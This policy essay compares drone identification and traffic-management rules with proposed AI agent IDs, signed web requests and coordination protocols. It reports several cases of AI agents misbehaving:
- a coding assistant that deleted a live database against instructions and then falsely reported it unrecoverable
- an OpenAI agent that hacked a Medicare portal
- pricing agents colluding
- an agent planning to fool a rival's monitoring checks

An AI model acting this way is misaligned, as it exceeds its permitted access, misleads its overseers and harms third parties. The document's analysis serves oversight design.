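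Home-built drones resemble agents that run on downloaded models in one important way, because rules for manufacturers miss both. But a hobbyist needs parts and time to build each drone, while someone who downloads a model can copy it perfectly at very little cost. The FAA also limits its exemption for home-built drones to education and recreation, whereas a business can often run an open-weight model for profit. And a user who controls all of an agent's software can delete any code that identifies it.

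The home-built exemption is therefore a poor precedent for open-weight agents. Checks at the point of entry would matter more for them, because a website can require identification no matter who built the agent.

### How far an agent can get before anyone reacts

A stray drone moves some tens of metres in the five seconds a provider has to warn others. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) observe in *Beyond the Sum* that agents can respond in milliseconds and that their users can start or stop them instantly. Agents that have to read web pages are often much slower, but many agents acting at once can make up for this. *How to Count AIs* mentions a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If 100 sub-agents each acted once a second, they would take 500 actions before a five-second warning was due.

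A drone's battery also limits the damage, because even an uncontrolled flight ends within minutes. A malfunctioning agent can affect systems in several countries and keep going until someone stops it or its money runs out. For four of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a task. That may reflect poor documentation, but they report that users of two browser agents can't easily intervene before a task ends.

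Large numbers of agents also make identities easy to create. Chan and colleagues warn that anonymity lets one person create many fake identities to undermine a network, such as an online voting system. If an airline limited each agent to holding four seats, a reseller could get around the limit by starting a thousand agents. The airline would have to apply the limit to the reseller, which requires knowing who is behind each agent.

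Digital services can delay an action and can often undo a mistake, which airspace doesn't allow. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour while someone reviews it, but a drone can't hover for an hour on a normal battery. A mid-air collision can't be reversed, but deleted data can sometimes be recovered. In one incident cited by *How to Count AIs*, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to make no changes, then falsely reported that the data was unrecoverable.

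Chan and colleagues point out that tools for undoing an agent's actions are useful even if few organisations adopt them. A bank that can reverse its own payments benefits immediately, whatever other banks do. Strategic deconfliction, by contrast, loses much of its benefit when some operators don't take part. Some harms are permanent, however, such as leaked medical records or money that a thief has already withdrawn, so it makes sense to delay an action that could cause such harm until someone has checked it.

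### Which conditions agents meet

| Drone mechanism | Condition it relies on | Do agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote ID and registration | An identifier stays with one lasting object | Rarely, though a person or company behind the agent can be lasting |
| Signed messages | Only one device holds the key | Not if copies share it |
| Strategic deconfliction | Every conflict appears as an overlap in space and time | Roughly, for seats, files and records; not for markets or conflicting plans |
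| Live conformance monitoring | Others have time to react, and a stray drone has limited reach | Only where services can delay, contain or undo actions |
| Aggregate conformance monitoring | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Only until someone changes the model, instructions or tools |
| FAA permission for BVLOS flights | One authority controls access and does not compete with operators | Within one organisation, but not across the web |
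| Remote ID built in by makers | The maker controls the whole product | For some hosted agents, but not for open-weight ones |
| Independent detection, such as radar | Observers can tell a drone from other traffic | Not reliably, because agents can imitate people |

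## What does the drone record suggest for agent IDs?

No general agent ID is in use yet. Researchers have described what one should contain, and a few companies sign the web requests their agents send. These signatures identify the company but not the user. Most design choices are still open, and drone regulators have already tried several of the options.

### What an agent ID would contain

Chan and colleagues describe an agent ID as a container of information about one agent instance. It could name the person or company responsible for the agent, once somebody has verified their identity and linked the agent to them. It could also hold certificates for claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, what data it collects or how much it may do without asking for permission. The issuer could later revoke a certificate.

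If an agent phoned a hotel to book a room, the hotel could use the agent's ID to check that a real person was responsible for the call. If the call turned out to be a scam, the police could find that person. The ID could also give a court evidence that the agent had made a contract on someone's behalf. Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, an ID could show the person's name only to authorised parties, or reveal only that somebody is responsible.

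They also point out limits. An agent ID is useless to a website that doesn't recognise it, so early adopters gain little. If the ID is only a label attached to the agent's output, someone can remove it. Tracing an agent to a person doesn't settle who is to blame, since an employee may have started the agent while a manager reviewed its work.

### Acting for users without posing as them

Services can't distinguish many agents' actions from those of their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards, argues that agents should use delegated authority instead. An agent would prove what the user had allowed it to do, while remaining identifiable as an agent. An email service could then let the agent read messages but not delete them, and the service's records would show whether the user or the agent had acted.

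OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens, can already do much of this when one organisation controls both the agents and the services. South finds it weaker across organisations. When one agent passes part of a job to another, there is no clear way to narrow the permissions at each step. Users may also face thousands of approval requests and start agreeing without reading them. Permissions are even harder to enforce for agents that operate a web browser, because they click on the page as a person would and bypass the interface where a service normally checks permissions.

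Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and official documents and rated only one as ready for production. That one identifies a running process, so it can show that a trusted program sent a request but not what the program will do next. They also cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone can't close the gaps and that agent identity needs basic research. That seems too pessimistic for the simpler job of finding out who is responsible, which doesn't require predicting an agent's behaviour.

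### Following one signed request

The most developed working scheme is Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog guide to the protocol. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, is the current draft standard. Like the drone protocol DRIP, Web Bot Auth uses a private key to sign messages and a public key to check them.

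Suppose a woman asks an agent to find two seats to Lisbon, and the agent runs on its provider's servers.

1. She signs in to the provider and describes the trip. The provider knows her account, but the airline knows nothing about her.
2. The agent decides to open the airline's search page. The provider's software adds the address where it publishes its public keys, then signs the request with its private key.
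3. The airline's server, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the list of public keys from a standard location at that address. It can store the list for later requests.
4. The server picks out the right key and checks the signature. It rejects the request if the signature has expired.
5. The airline applies its own rules. It might admit the agent, limit how often it can search, or refuse it.
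6. To buy the seats, the agent logs in to the woman's airline account or enters her details. The airline now learns who the customer is, but from the login or the form, not from the signature.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a signed request from OpenAI's agent. Its main fields are:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Gives the address of the company whose key signed the request, in this case ChatGPT's |
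| Key ID | Shows which of the company's public keys to use |
| Created and expires | Limit how long the signature is valid, here to one hour |
| Nonce | A one-off value that helps a website spot a copied request |
| Tag | Marks the signature as belonging to Web Bot Auth |
| Algorithm | Names the signing method |

The signature is the same size as DRIP's. A signature of that size strains a drone's Bluetooth link but adds almost nothing to the data sent when loading a web page.

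A valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding OpenAI's key. It doesn't name the woman, distinguish her agent from everyone else's, or show that she approved the purchase. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that a search crawler works for the business that runs it, whereas an agent booking a flight works for an end user. A signature made with the provider's key therefore suits the crawler better than the agent.

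### How many agents identify themselves

Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a vendor page, reports that OpenAI signs its agents' traffic and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, does so by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check the signatures. Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, on the same kind of signature so that merchants could recognise approved shopping agents.

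The formal standard is behind schedule. The IETF working group was due to send its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but the draft's IETF history page shows that the group adopted this version only on 1 September.

Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, one signed its requests and seven published stable identifying details. The index counts products rather than traffic, so it doesn't show how often the agents visiting a website identify themselves. Counting signatures at the website wouldn't show this either, because the count would miss agents that don't sign. Similarly, ASSURE's receivers couldn't measure compliance with Remote ID because they didn't detect drones that broadcast nothing.

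### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to a general duty of disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers whose AI systems deal directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's transparency duties take effect in August 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

That wording covers an agent that phones a hotel receptionist, but probably not one that fills in the hotel's booking form, because no person is at the other end of the form. Article 50 also requires disclosure only that the system is AI, not who sent it, so it would give little help to a website trying to trace a misbehaving agent.

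In April 2026, the United States still had no federal law on AI identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper covering five areas of work, but it gave no guidance on how to implement any of them. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had set out who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm.

### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the label that Perplexity declined to use for its shopping assistant was a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the software in use to each website. Amazon claims that Perplexity's Comet browser misrepresented itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion.

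Amazon argues that a company offering to buy from other businesses for its customers should operate openly and accept a refusal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps dealing with restaurants. Disguising an agent also costs the website money. Amazon told the court that its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

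Perplexity replies that the assistant is software acting for a customer who is entitled to shop there. It compares the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned in its appeal that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that users had chosen to install. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject that reading.

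The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's assistant in August 2026. Because the anti-hacking law also carries criminal penalties, the judges interpreted its ambiguities against liability. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution. MediaPost reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, which left the ruling in place.

Neither decision settles whether an agent must identify itself, and Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Yet Amazon recognised Muse well enough to show users a warning, so it didn't need Muse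 to identify itself in order to block it.

Meta would have gained nothing by signing Muse's requests, and doing so might have gotten Muse blocked sooner. By contrast, a drone owner who fits Remote ID gets to keep flying. A disclosure rule for shopping agents may need to offer a similar benefit, such as a right to enter shops on published terms. Shops would then lose some of their freedom to choose whom they deal with, which Amazon would certainly resist.

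### The Medicare portal breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

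Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
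| 11 September | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the vulnerability |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

An agent ID would probably not have prevented the break-in. The agent found a flaw that let it give the server instructions without an account or password, so the server never checked its identity. A valid OpenAI signature might even have made the portal more likely to let it in. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A rule that covered only released products would not have applied to it.

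Signed requests could have helped after the breach. The portal's logs would have identified OpenAI from the first morning, although someone would still have had to check them. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Each agency could have searched its own logs for the signature instead of relying on OpenAI's account of where the agent had been.

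But the delay had little to do with identification. OpenAI knew whose agent it was, and its email came 29 days after 12 August, the latest possible date of its internal record. A reporting deadline and a proper contact at the agency would have done more than an ID to shorten the delay. The FAA gives drone makers 15 days to report a defect that makes a drone noncompliant. The same limit, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

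### Put the duty on the host

Remote ID worked best when owners had nothing to do, and few of those whose drones lacked built-in equipment registered an add-on module.

Web Bot Auth follows this lesson for agents that run on a company's servers. The provider holds the key and signs every request, and the user may never know it. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore extends this to other companies' agents by signing their requests by default. Default signing is probably the quickest way to reach wide coverage, because one host can sign for thousands of agents whose developers would never have set it up themselves.

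Signing requests is harder for software that runs on the user's own machine. If the provider put its private key in a downloadable browser, someone would soon extract it and sign requests in the provider's name. Perplexity could avoid this by signing on its servers, which already send the assistant its instructions. However, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. A provider that signed each request might look more involved in gaining access, so its lawyers could advise against it.

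Agents built on open-weight models may have no host. The duty then falls on the user, and judging by the drone figures, many users would probably ignore it. The remaining option is to check agents at the point of entry.

### Sign identities from the start

The FAA launched Remote ID without signatures, and the ones DRIP offers are still experimental. Once thousands of products work without signatures, each company has little reason to be the first to add them.

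The record for agents is mixed. South recounts that the Model Context Protocol, the leading method of connecting AI models to tools and data, initially had no authentication, which its developers added after feedback from users. The protocol also let any program register itself with a server, which produced large numbers of anonymous clients.

Web Bot Auth had signatures from the beginning. They are badly needed because anyone can type whatever they like in the older user-agent string. In Cloudflare's example of a signed request from one of its own tools, the string still describes Chrome on a Windows computer, and only the signature and the key address show who really sent it.

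Critics worry about who controls the recognition of agents. The website Agent Community accepts that signing each request is the right long-term method, but objects that Cloudflare's version lets the company both decide which agents to recognise and control their access to websites. Operators register their keys with Cloudflare to be recognised, and Cloudflare also filters traffic for the websites they want to visit. For drones, DRIP lets national aviation authorities decide who may run a registry.

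This complaint about registration is serious, but it is a poor reason to delay signing. Without signatures, filtering companies have to guess which visitors are agents with private methods that outsiders can't check, which gives those companies more power. A newer format would also let a website import keys from several registries, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. Websites could then choose whose lists to trust, though many may accept whatever lists their filtering company supplies.

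### Build the look-up before the mandate

When full enforcement of Remote ID began, police still waited up to two days for a drone owner's name, although NASA had shown long before that a computer could find it in about a second. Owners were therefore paying for identification that most officers couldn't use.

For AI agents, only the first step of the look-up exists: a website can trace a signature to the company that made it. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let each company publish a card with its identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. To identify the user behind an agent, an investigator has to approach the company with whatever legal order the case requires, and none of these drafts creates a common procedure for doing so.

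The Medicare breach showed that an agent's developer can also struggle to reach the organisation its agent has harmed. OpenAI knew which organisation that was, but wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. A useful look-up service would therefore list security contacts for websites as well as for agents.

Before making IDs compulsory, a government could run a trial in which real investigators trace agents to users under their normal legal procedures. A technical demonstration like NASA's isn't enough, because the obstacles police faced were largely matters of policy.

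Officials may object that no one will build a system for looking up agent IDs until the IDs are required. The drone record partly supports this, since the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security each waited for the other even after the drone ID rule was in force. A legislature could pass the mandate but delay its start until the look-up system meets a target, such as answering nine in ten lawful requests within an hour. Agencies that dislike the mandate could then block it by never meeting the target, so the law would also need to hold someone accountable for the delay.

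### Show the public less than investigators can see

Remote ID does not reveal the owner's name, but it shows anyone nearby where the operator is so that an officer can walk up to them. The people who run a website have no comparable reason to know where an agent's user is.

Current agent schemes follow this lesson fairly well. Web Bot Auth shows the website the provider's name and leaves the user's details with the provider. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity information.

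*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further and proposes letting a website separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much an agent sends, without tying any request to a particular sender. Cryptographers usually do this with tokens that an issuer signs without seeing them. A website can verify each token and reject it if it is reused, but neither the website nor the issuer can tell who is using it.

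The case for anonymity is strong when an agent only reads. People can look up an illness, a divorce lawyer or a union without giving their names, and they shouldn't lose that privacy because they use software to do it. A journalist may not want a company to know that her newspaper is examining its prices. Shops could also use an agent's identity against its user, for instance by charging more if the agent's past purchases show that it rarely compares prices. Websites can fairly complain that one agent can load thousands of pages, but they can limit volume without learning names.

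Anonymity is harder to defend when an agent makes a contract, publishes something or changes other people's data, because anyone who suffers a loss needs to be able to find the person responsible. The drone rules make a similar, rough distinction by exempting recreational drones that weigh 0.55 pounds or less. An equivalent rule for agents would exempt those that only read public pages, but require an ID, visible to investigators, for actions that bind or could harm someone else.

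The Medicare case is hard to place on either side of that line, because the agent started out reading public statistics. Requiring identification from every reader of that portal would have ended anonymous access to its public data without fixing the flaw.

It also exposes a weakness in having providers hold users' identities. A provider may be slow to disclose information that embarrasses it or a good customer, and in this case OpenAI itself was responsible for the agent. Remote ID avoids that conflict because the FAA holds the names and doesn't run a drone fleet. An independent intermediary could do the same for agents, but thieves and governments would want its record of who used which agent. Deleting the records after a short, fixed period would limit the damage from a leak.

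### Keep policing and coordination apart

The FAA first planned to identify drones over the same internet network that would later support traffic management. After it dropped that plan, identification and traffic management developed separately. Delivery companies around Dallas coordinated their flights using flight plan identifiers and single-purpose access tokens, so they could change their rules for sharing airspace without hobbyists having to replace the transmitters that identify their drones.

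This is the weakest of the five lessons, because it rests largely on one decision. The FAA had other reasons to drop the internet connection, including cost and the risk of outages. Europe has since put network identification and flight authorisation into a single legal framework. Its progress has been slow, but the shortage of designated airspace explains that better than combining the two does.

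Agent schemes are starting to combine identification with coordination. The proposed Signature Agent card would list a company's identity alongside its agents' expected request rate. That is harmless while the card describes only a company. If designers extended it to individual users, a website that needed only the expected number of searches would also receive the searcher's identity. The delegated tokens that South favours are closer to the drone model, because each can grant a limited permission for one task.

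An airline can't hold a reseller to a four-seat limit if the reseller's thousand agents all carry separate, unconnected identifiers. The provider could solve this by giving all of one user's agents the same code at that airline and a different code at each other company. The airline could then count seats per customer without learning the customer's name, and an investigator with a court order could still ask the provider whose code it was. A reseller with accounts at several providers would get several codes, though, and the airline would need another way to connect them, such as the payment card.

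## Can AI agents share and keep to plans as drones do?

An agent ID can show a warehouse whom an agent works for, but it can't stop two honest agents from getting in each other's way. Drone operators avoid such conflicts by declaring operational intents and checking them for overlaps. The same method works for agents booking a loading dock, but not for agents setting prices in competing shops, because those agents can do harm even when their plans don't conflict.

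### What an agent would declare

A drone's plan needs little more than blocks of airspace and times. An agent's plan would have to list the resources it will touch, the changes it may make to them, a time limit and the person who authorised it. For a haulage company's agent that has to book a loading dock, it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Drone | Agent booking a dock |
|---|---|---|
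| Resource | Blocks of airspace | Dock 4 at a named warehouse |
| Permitted changes | Fly through the blocks | Make, move or cancel one booking of its own |
| Time limit | Entry and exit times for each block | One hour on Thursday morning; authority to book ends on Wednesday at 18:00 |
| Responsible party | The operator | The haulier's logistics manager |

A plan shows others what an agent is about to do, whereas the delegated tokens that South recommends set out what it is allowed to do. The haulier's agent may have permission to book any dock at the warehouse, but other companies only need to know which one it plans to book.

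Wording causes more trouble for agents than for drones, because latitude and altitude mean the same thing to every service provider. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July, even though both have followed the agreed format. A dock booking for 10:15 could mean that the lorry reaches the gate then or that unloading starts then. Companies therefore have to agree on definitions before software can compare their plans.

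### Two lorries and one loading dock

Freight companies already use agents for some of this work. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company HappyRobot negotiate rates and handle bookings for firms including DHL and Ryder, though the carriers they deal with still mostly use people.

Suppose a furniture company and a frozen-food supplier both use AI agents, and each company needs dock 4 on Thursday morning. The warehouse keeps the dock's calendar and gives it a new version number after every change.

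1. The food supplier's agent reads the calendar, which is at version 41 and shows the dock free from 9:00 to 12:00.
2. The furniture company's agent reads the same version, then spends four minutes comparing drivers.
3. The food agent books 9:30 to 10:15 and cites version 41. The calendar accepts the booking and moves to version 42.
4. The furniture agent requests 10:00 to 11:00 and also cites version 41. The calendar rejects the request and returns the food supplier's new booking.
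5. The furniture agent confirms that its driver can come later, requests 10:15 to 11:15 and cites version 42. The calendar accepts.

The same check stops a drone service provider from registering a flight based on old information. Unlike the discovery service, though, the warehouse holds the bookings themselves, so it could have rejected the 10:00 request as an overlap even without version numbers.

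The version check matters when an agent's choice depends on more than whether the slot is open. For example, the furniture agent might pick 11:00 because the calendar shows a forklift free then, but the food agent takes the forklift first. The slot is still open, but the furniture agent's plan no longer works. A version number that covers the whole day's calendar makes the furniture agent check the calendar again.

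The warehouse is a central authority, but only over its own docks. The two companies don't need to share a provider or show each other their delivery schedules. A journey is harder to coordinate when it depends on facilities with different owners. If the lorry also needs a ferry, the agent might book the dock but fail to get a place on the ferry, so it needs a way to hold one provisionally while it books the other.

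### Three sellers whose plans never overlap

Suppose three shops sell the same kettle on an online marketplace. Each pays $10 for it wholesale and has an agent told to maximise profit. Each agent declares that it will change the price of its own listing, between $10 and $20, at any time this month. The plans share no resource, so a conflict check would pass all three.

At $12, the shops share 300 buyers a day and earn $200 each. One agent tries $15, and the others follow. Only 270 people now buy a kettle, but each shop earns $450.

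If one agent then cut its price to $14 and nobody responded, its shop would win all 280 people willing to pay that much and earn $1,120 a day. But its rivals' agents match the cut within a minute. In that minute the shop sells less than one extra kettle on average, and afterwards each of the three shops earns about $373 a day. An agent that learns this stops cutting prices. Trying a higher price also risks little money, because the agent can reverse it a minute later if nobody follows.

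Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with three to eight competing agents that all had the same wholesale price. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even with no direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Reid and colleagues also cite some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted algorithmic pricing. The software didn't use language models and could not communicate with its rivals.

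Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also end up with equal prices if they competed hard. But those competitive prices would be near $10. Anthropic knew its agents' costs, but a marketplace usually doesn't know what its sellers pay.

Declared plans could even make this problem worse. If agents had to publish next week's prices, an agent could announce an increase, see whether its rivals announced the same, and withdraw it if they didn't, without losing any sales.

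### What separates the dock from the kettles

Anyone who compares the two dock bookings can see the conflict, and both companies want to find it because neither gains from having two lorries at one door. Comparing the kettle sellers' plans shows no conflict, and the sellers profit from the result. The customers who lose out have no plan in the system.

Some conflicts fall between these cases because agents use up a shared supply. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Together the requests overwhelmed the queue, although no two of them clashed as flights do. Declared plans can deal with this if they include amounts, because a program can add up the amounts and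 stop at the limit. Reid and colleagues argue that the shared platform has to enforce such limits, since a company that restrains its agents will lose out to others that don't.

For prices, somebody has to monitor the results instead of the plans, and the marketplace is best placed to do it. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace look for prices that move together and automatically suspend the agents involved. They also propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect, mainly to prevent sudden market swings.

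A delay might also weaken collusion. If every price change took a day to appear, and rivals didn't know about it in advance, the shop that cut its price to $14 would earn an extra $670 before the others caught up. It would then earn about $77 a day less than it did before the cut, so an agent that planned more than nine days ahead might still decide against cutting.

### What current protocols offer

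Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol for handing a task from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that each agent publishes a "card" at a standard web address, listing what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The agent that hands over a task can follow its progress through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed".

The July version of MCP, a protocol for connecting AI agents to tools, treats every request as independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to store something between requests, such as a provisional booking, it gives the agent a reference to include in its next request. The protocol lets each server determine what, if anything, that reference reserves.

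Both protocols help an agent discover what other agents can do, but not what they plan to do. A card can show that an agent books loading docks, but not that it plans to book dock 4 on Thursday. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a technical reference, lists Agent2Agent's basic objects as cards, messages, tasks and notification settings, with nothing for a reservation or a lock. Agent2Agent also deliberately hides an agent's internal plan from the agents it works with. That doesn't rule out declared plans, since drone providers tell each other which blocks of airspace they plan to use without revealing how their drones fly.

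Databases have offered locks and version checks for decades. Git, which most programmers use to share code, refuses an ordinary update based on an out-of-date copy, and web servers can do the same for files. A warehouse could therefore build the dock calendar today and connect it to agents through MCP. The missing parts are those that would make many owners' systems work together:

| Need | American drone network | Agent2Agent | MCP | Databases and Git |
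|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find others' plans | Discovery service | No | No | Within one system |
| Reserve a resource | Registered blocks of airspace | No | Up to each server | Locks |
| Reject requests based on old information | Version check | No | Up to each server | Yes |
| Report progress | Flight states | Task states | Optional extension | Rarely |
| Settle who goes first | Network rules | No | No | Up to each owner |
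| Test newcomers | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Version checks suit agents better than locks do, because an agent may think for several minutes. A warehouse could compromise by letting an agent hold a slot for two minutes.

Priority rules matter because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each agent a different number can help groups of nine agents share limited capacity. Groups using Gemini completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs with different numbers, 5.50 when all nine agents had the same number, and 5.04 with no numbers. Groups using a model called Sol also improved, from 6.00 to 7.25, but agents using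 Haiku chose the same option whatever the researchers did.

For models that respond to them, a platform may only have to hand out different random numbers, without planning anyone's work. Someone with authority over the dock still has to decide whether frozen food should go ahead of furniture, because that can't be settled with random numbers.

Like the entry test for drone providers, a test for agents could send an old version number and check that the agent replans. But the developer could replace the agent's model the next day, so the test would have to run automatically and often. Reid and colleagues also want companies to test their agents together in a shared environment, because no company can examine a competitor's agent on its own.

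### Separate agents or one coordinator

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study tested up to five models on 77 scenarios, usually running each 20 times. In these scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared the machines that tested their code before a release, patients shared a clinic's full calendar, and groups shared a food order or travel booking.

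The next table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. The clinic figures show how often agents booked an urgent patient in time and also rebooked anyone they had displaced. The other figures show the value achieved as a share of the best possible.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
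|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the food and travel scenarios, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The coordinator read every user's request in full, and rival companies would rarely agree to that. So although these results appear to favour central coordination, the remedies that worked without a coordinator matter more for a federated system.

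In the code release, separate agents did much better once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Opus 5 agents reached about 97% of the best possible value without a leader, and Sonnet 5 agents did about as well when they were also told to drop the last item. In the clinic, shared booking instructions raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the rates their coordinators achieved.

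The food and travel scenarios most closely resemble the flight-plan version check. Agents often placed the group's order before a user's request had reached them. The request had been sent to the right agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent could see it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues therefore blocked each order until the agent had read its messages.

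They tried this on runs that had previously failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the block, compared with 45.5% of plain reruns. Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3% and 30.3%, respectively. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. Like the discovery service, the block ensures that an agent has current information but can't make the agent use it well. Even agents that had seen the request honoured it only 56% to 68% of the time.

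The computing budget was different because somebody had to rank each researcher's jobs against everyone else's. A lead agent helped there, even when it could only advise. UTM mostly avoids such rankings by serving flights in the order they are filed. Companies that reject first-come, first-served and can't agree on another rule in advance probably need someone to rank their requests.

A ranking also depends on honest claims. NASA's advisers worried that drone operators would exaggerate their priority, and agents may do so without being told to. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made unsupported statements about people in more than half of the Claude teams' food and travel runs. However, another AI model made that judgement, and nobody checked it against human ratings.

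### Making someone responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked for the same organisation towards the same goal. A manager agent and eight programming agents, all using the same Claude model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the task showed which requirement the agents would sacrifice.

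With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, software built by teams caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The gap did not depend simply on capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one, at 3 points, on a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation.

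The agents' transcripts suggest that agents in teams left responsibility to one another. They were less likely to test the finished software, notice the danger to patients and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. With one programmer named as safety lead, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

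This is a reason not to make safety everyone's job in a federated system. The FAA's 2018 plan for UTM avoided that by naming a primary responsible party for nearly every task. But the safety lead in these experiments could change any file in the project, and no company would give a competitor that power over its agents. The nearest equivalent is an owner with the final say over its own dock or marketplace. Rivals could adopt a written specification more easily, because it puts nobody in control. How much it would help them is uncertain, because the teams in these experiments shared a goal and used only Claude models.

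### Checking an agent against its plan

Conformance monitoring is easiest when the plan is precise and the owner of the resource keeps a log. If the haulier's agent may change only its own booking, and the warehouse's log shows that the agent cancelled the food supplier's booking, the agent has not kept to its plan. The log is also more trustworthy than a drone's reports of its own position, because the warehouse's computer writes the log, not the agent.

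That independence matters because an agent may try to deceive the others. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. One agent planned to make its version give a false answer to automated checks, so that a rival's monitoring software would identify it as the rival's version.

But a warehouse that can recognise a forbidden cancellation can usually refuse it, which is better than sending a warning afterwards. A target like the 95% for drones would also make little sense, since an agent could keep to its plan for 999 actions and then delete a database.

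Monitoring is more useful for departures from a plan that nobody can block. A lorry may still be at the dock when its slot ends, or an agent may stop responding while it holds a booking. The next company in line then needs a warning, as nearby operators do when a drone strays. Agent2Agent has no standard way to send one. Ghumare lists nine task states, including failed and cancelled, but none for a task still running outside its declared limits.

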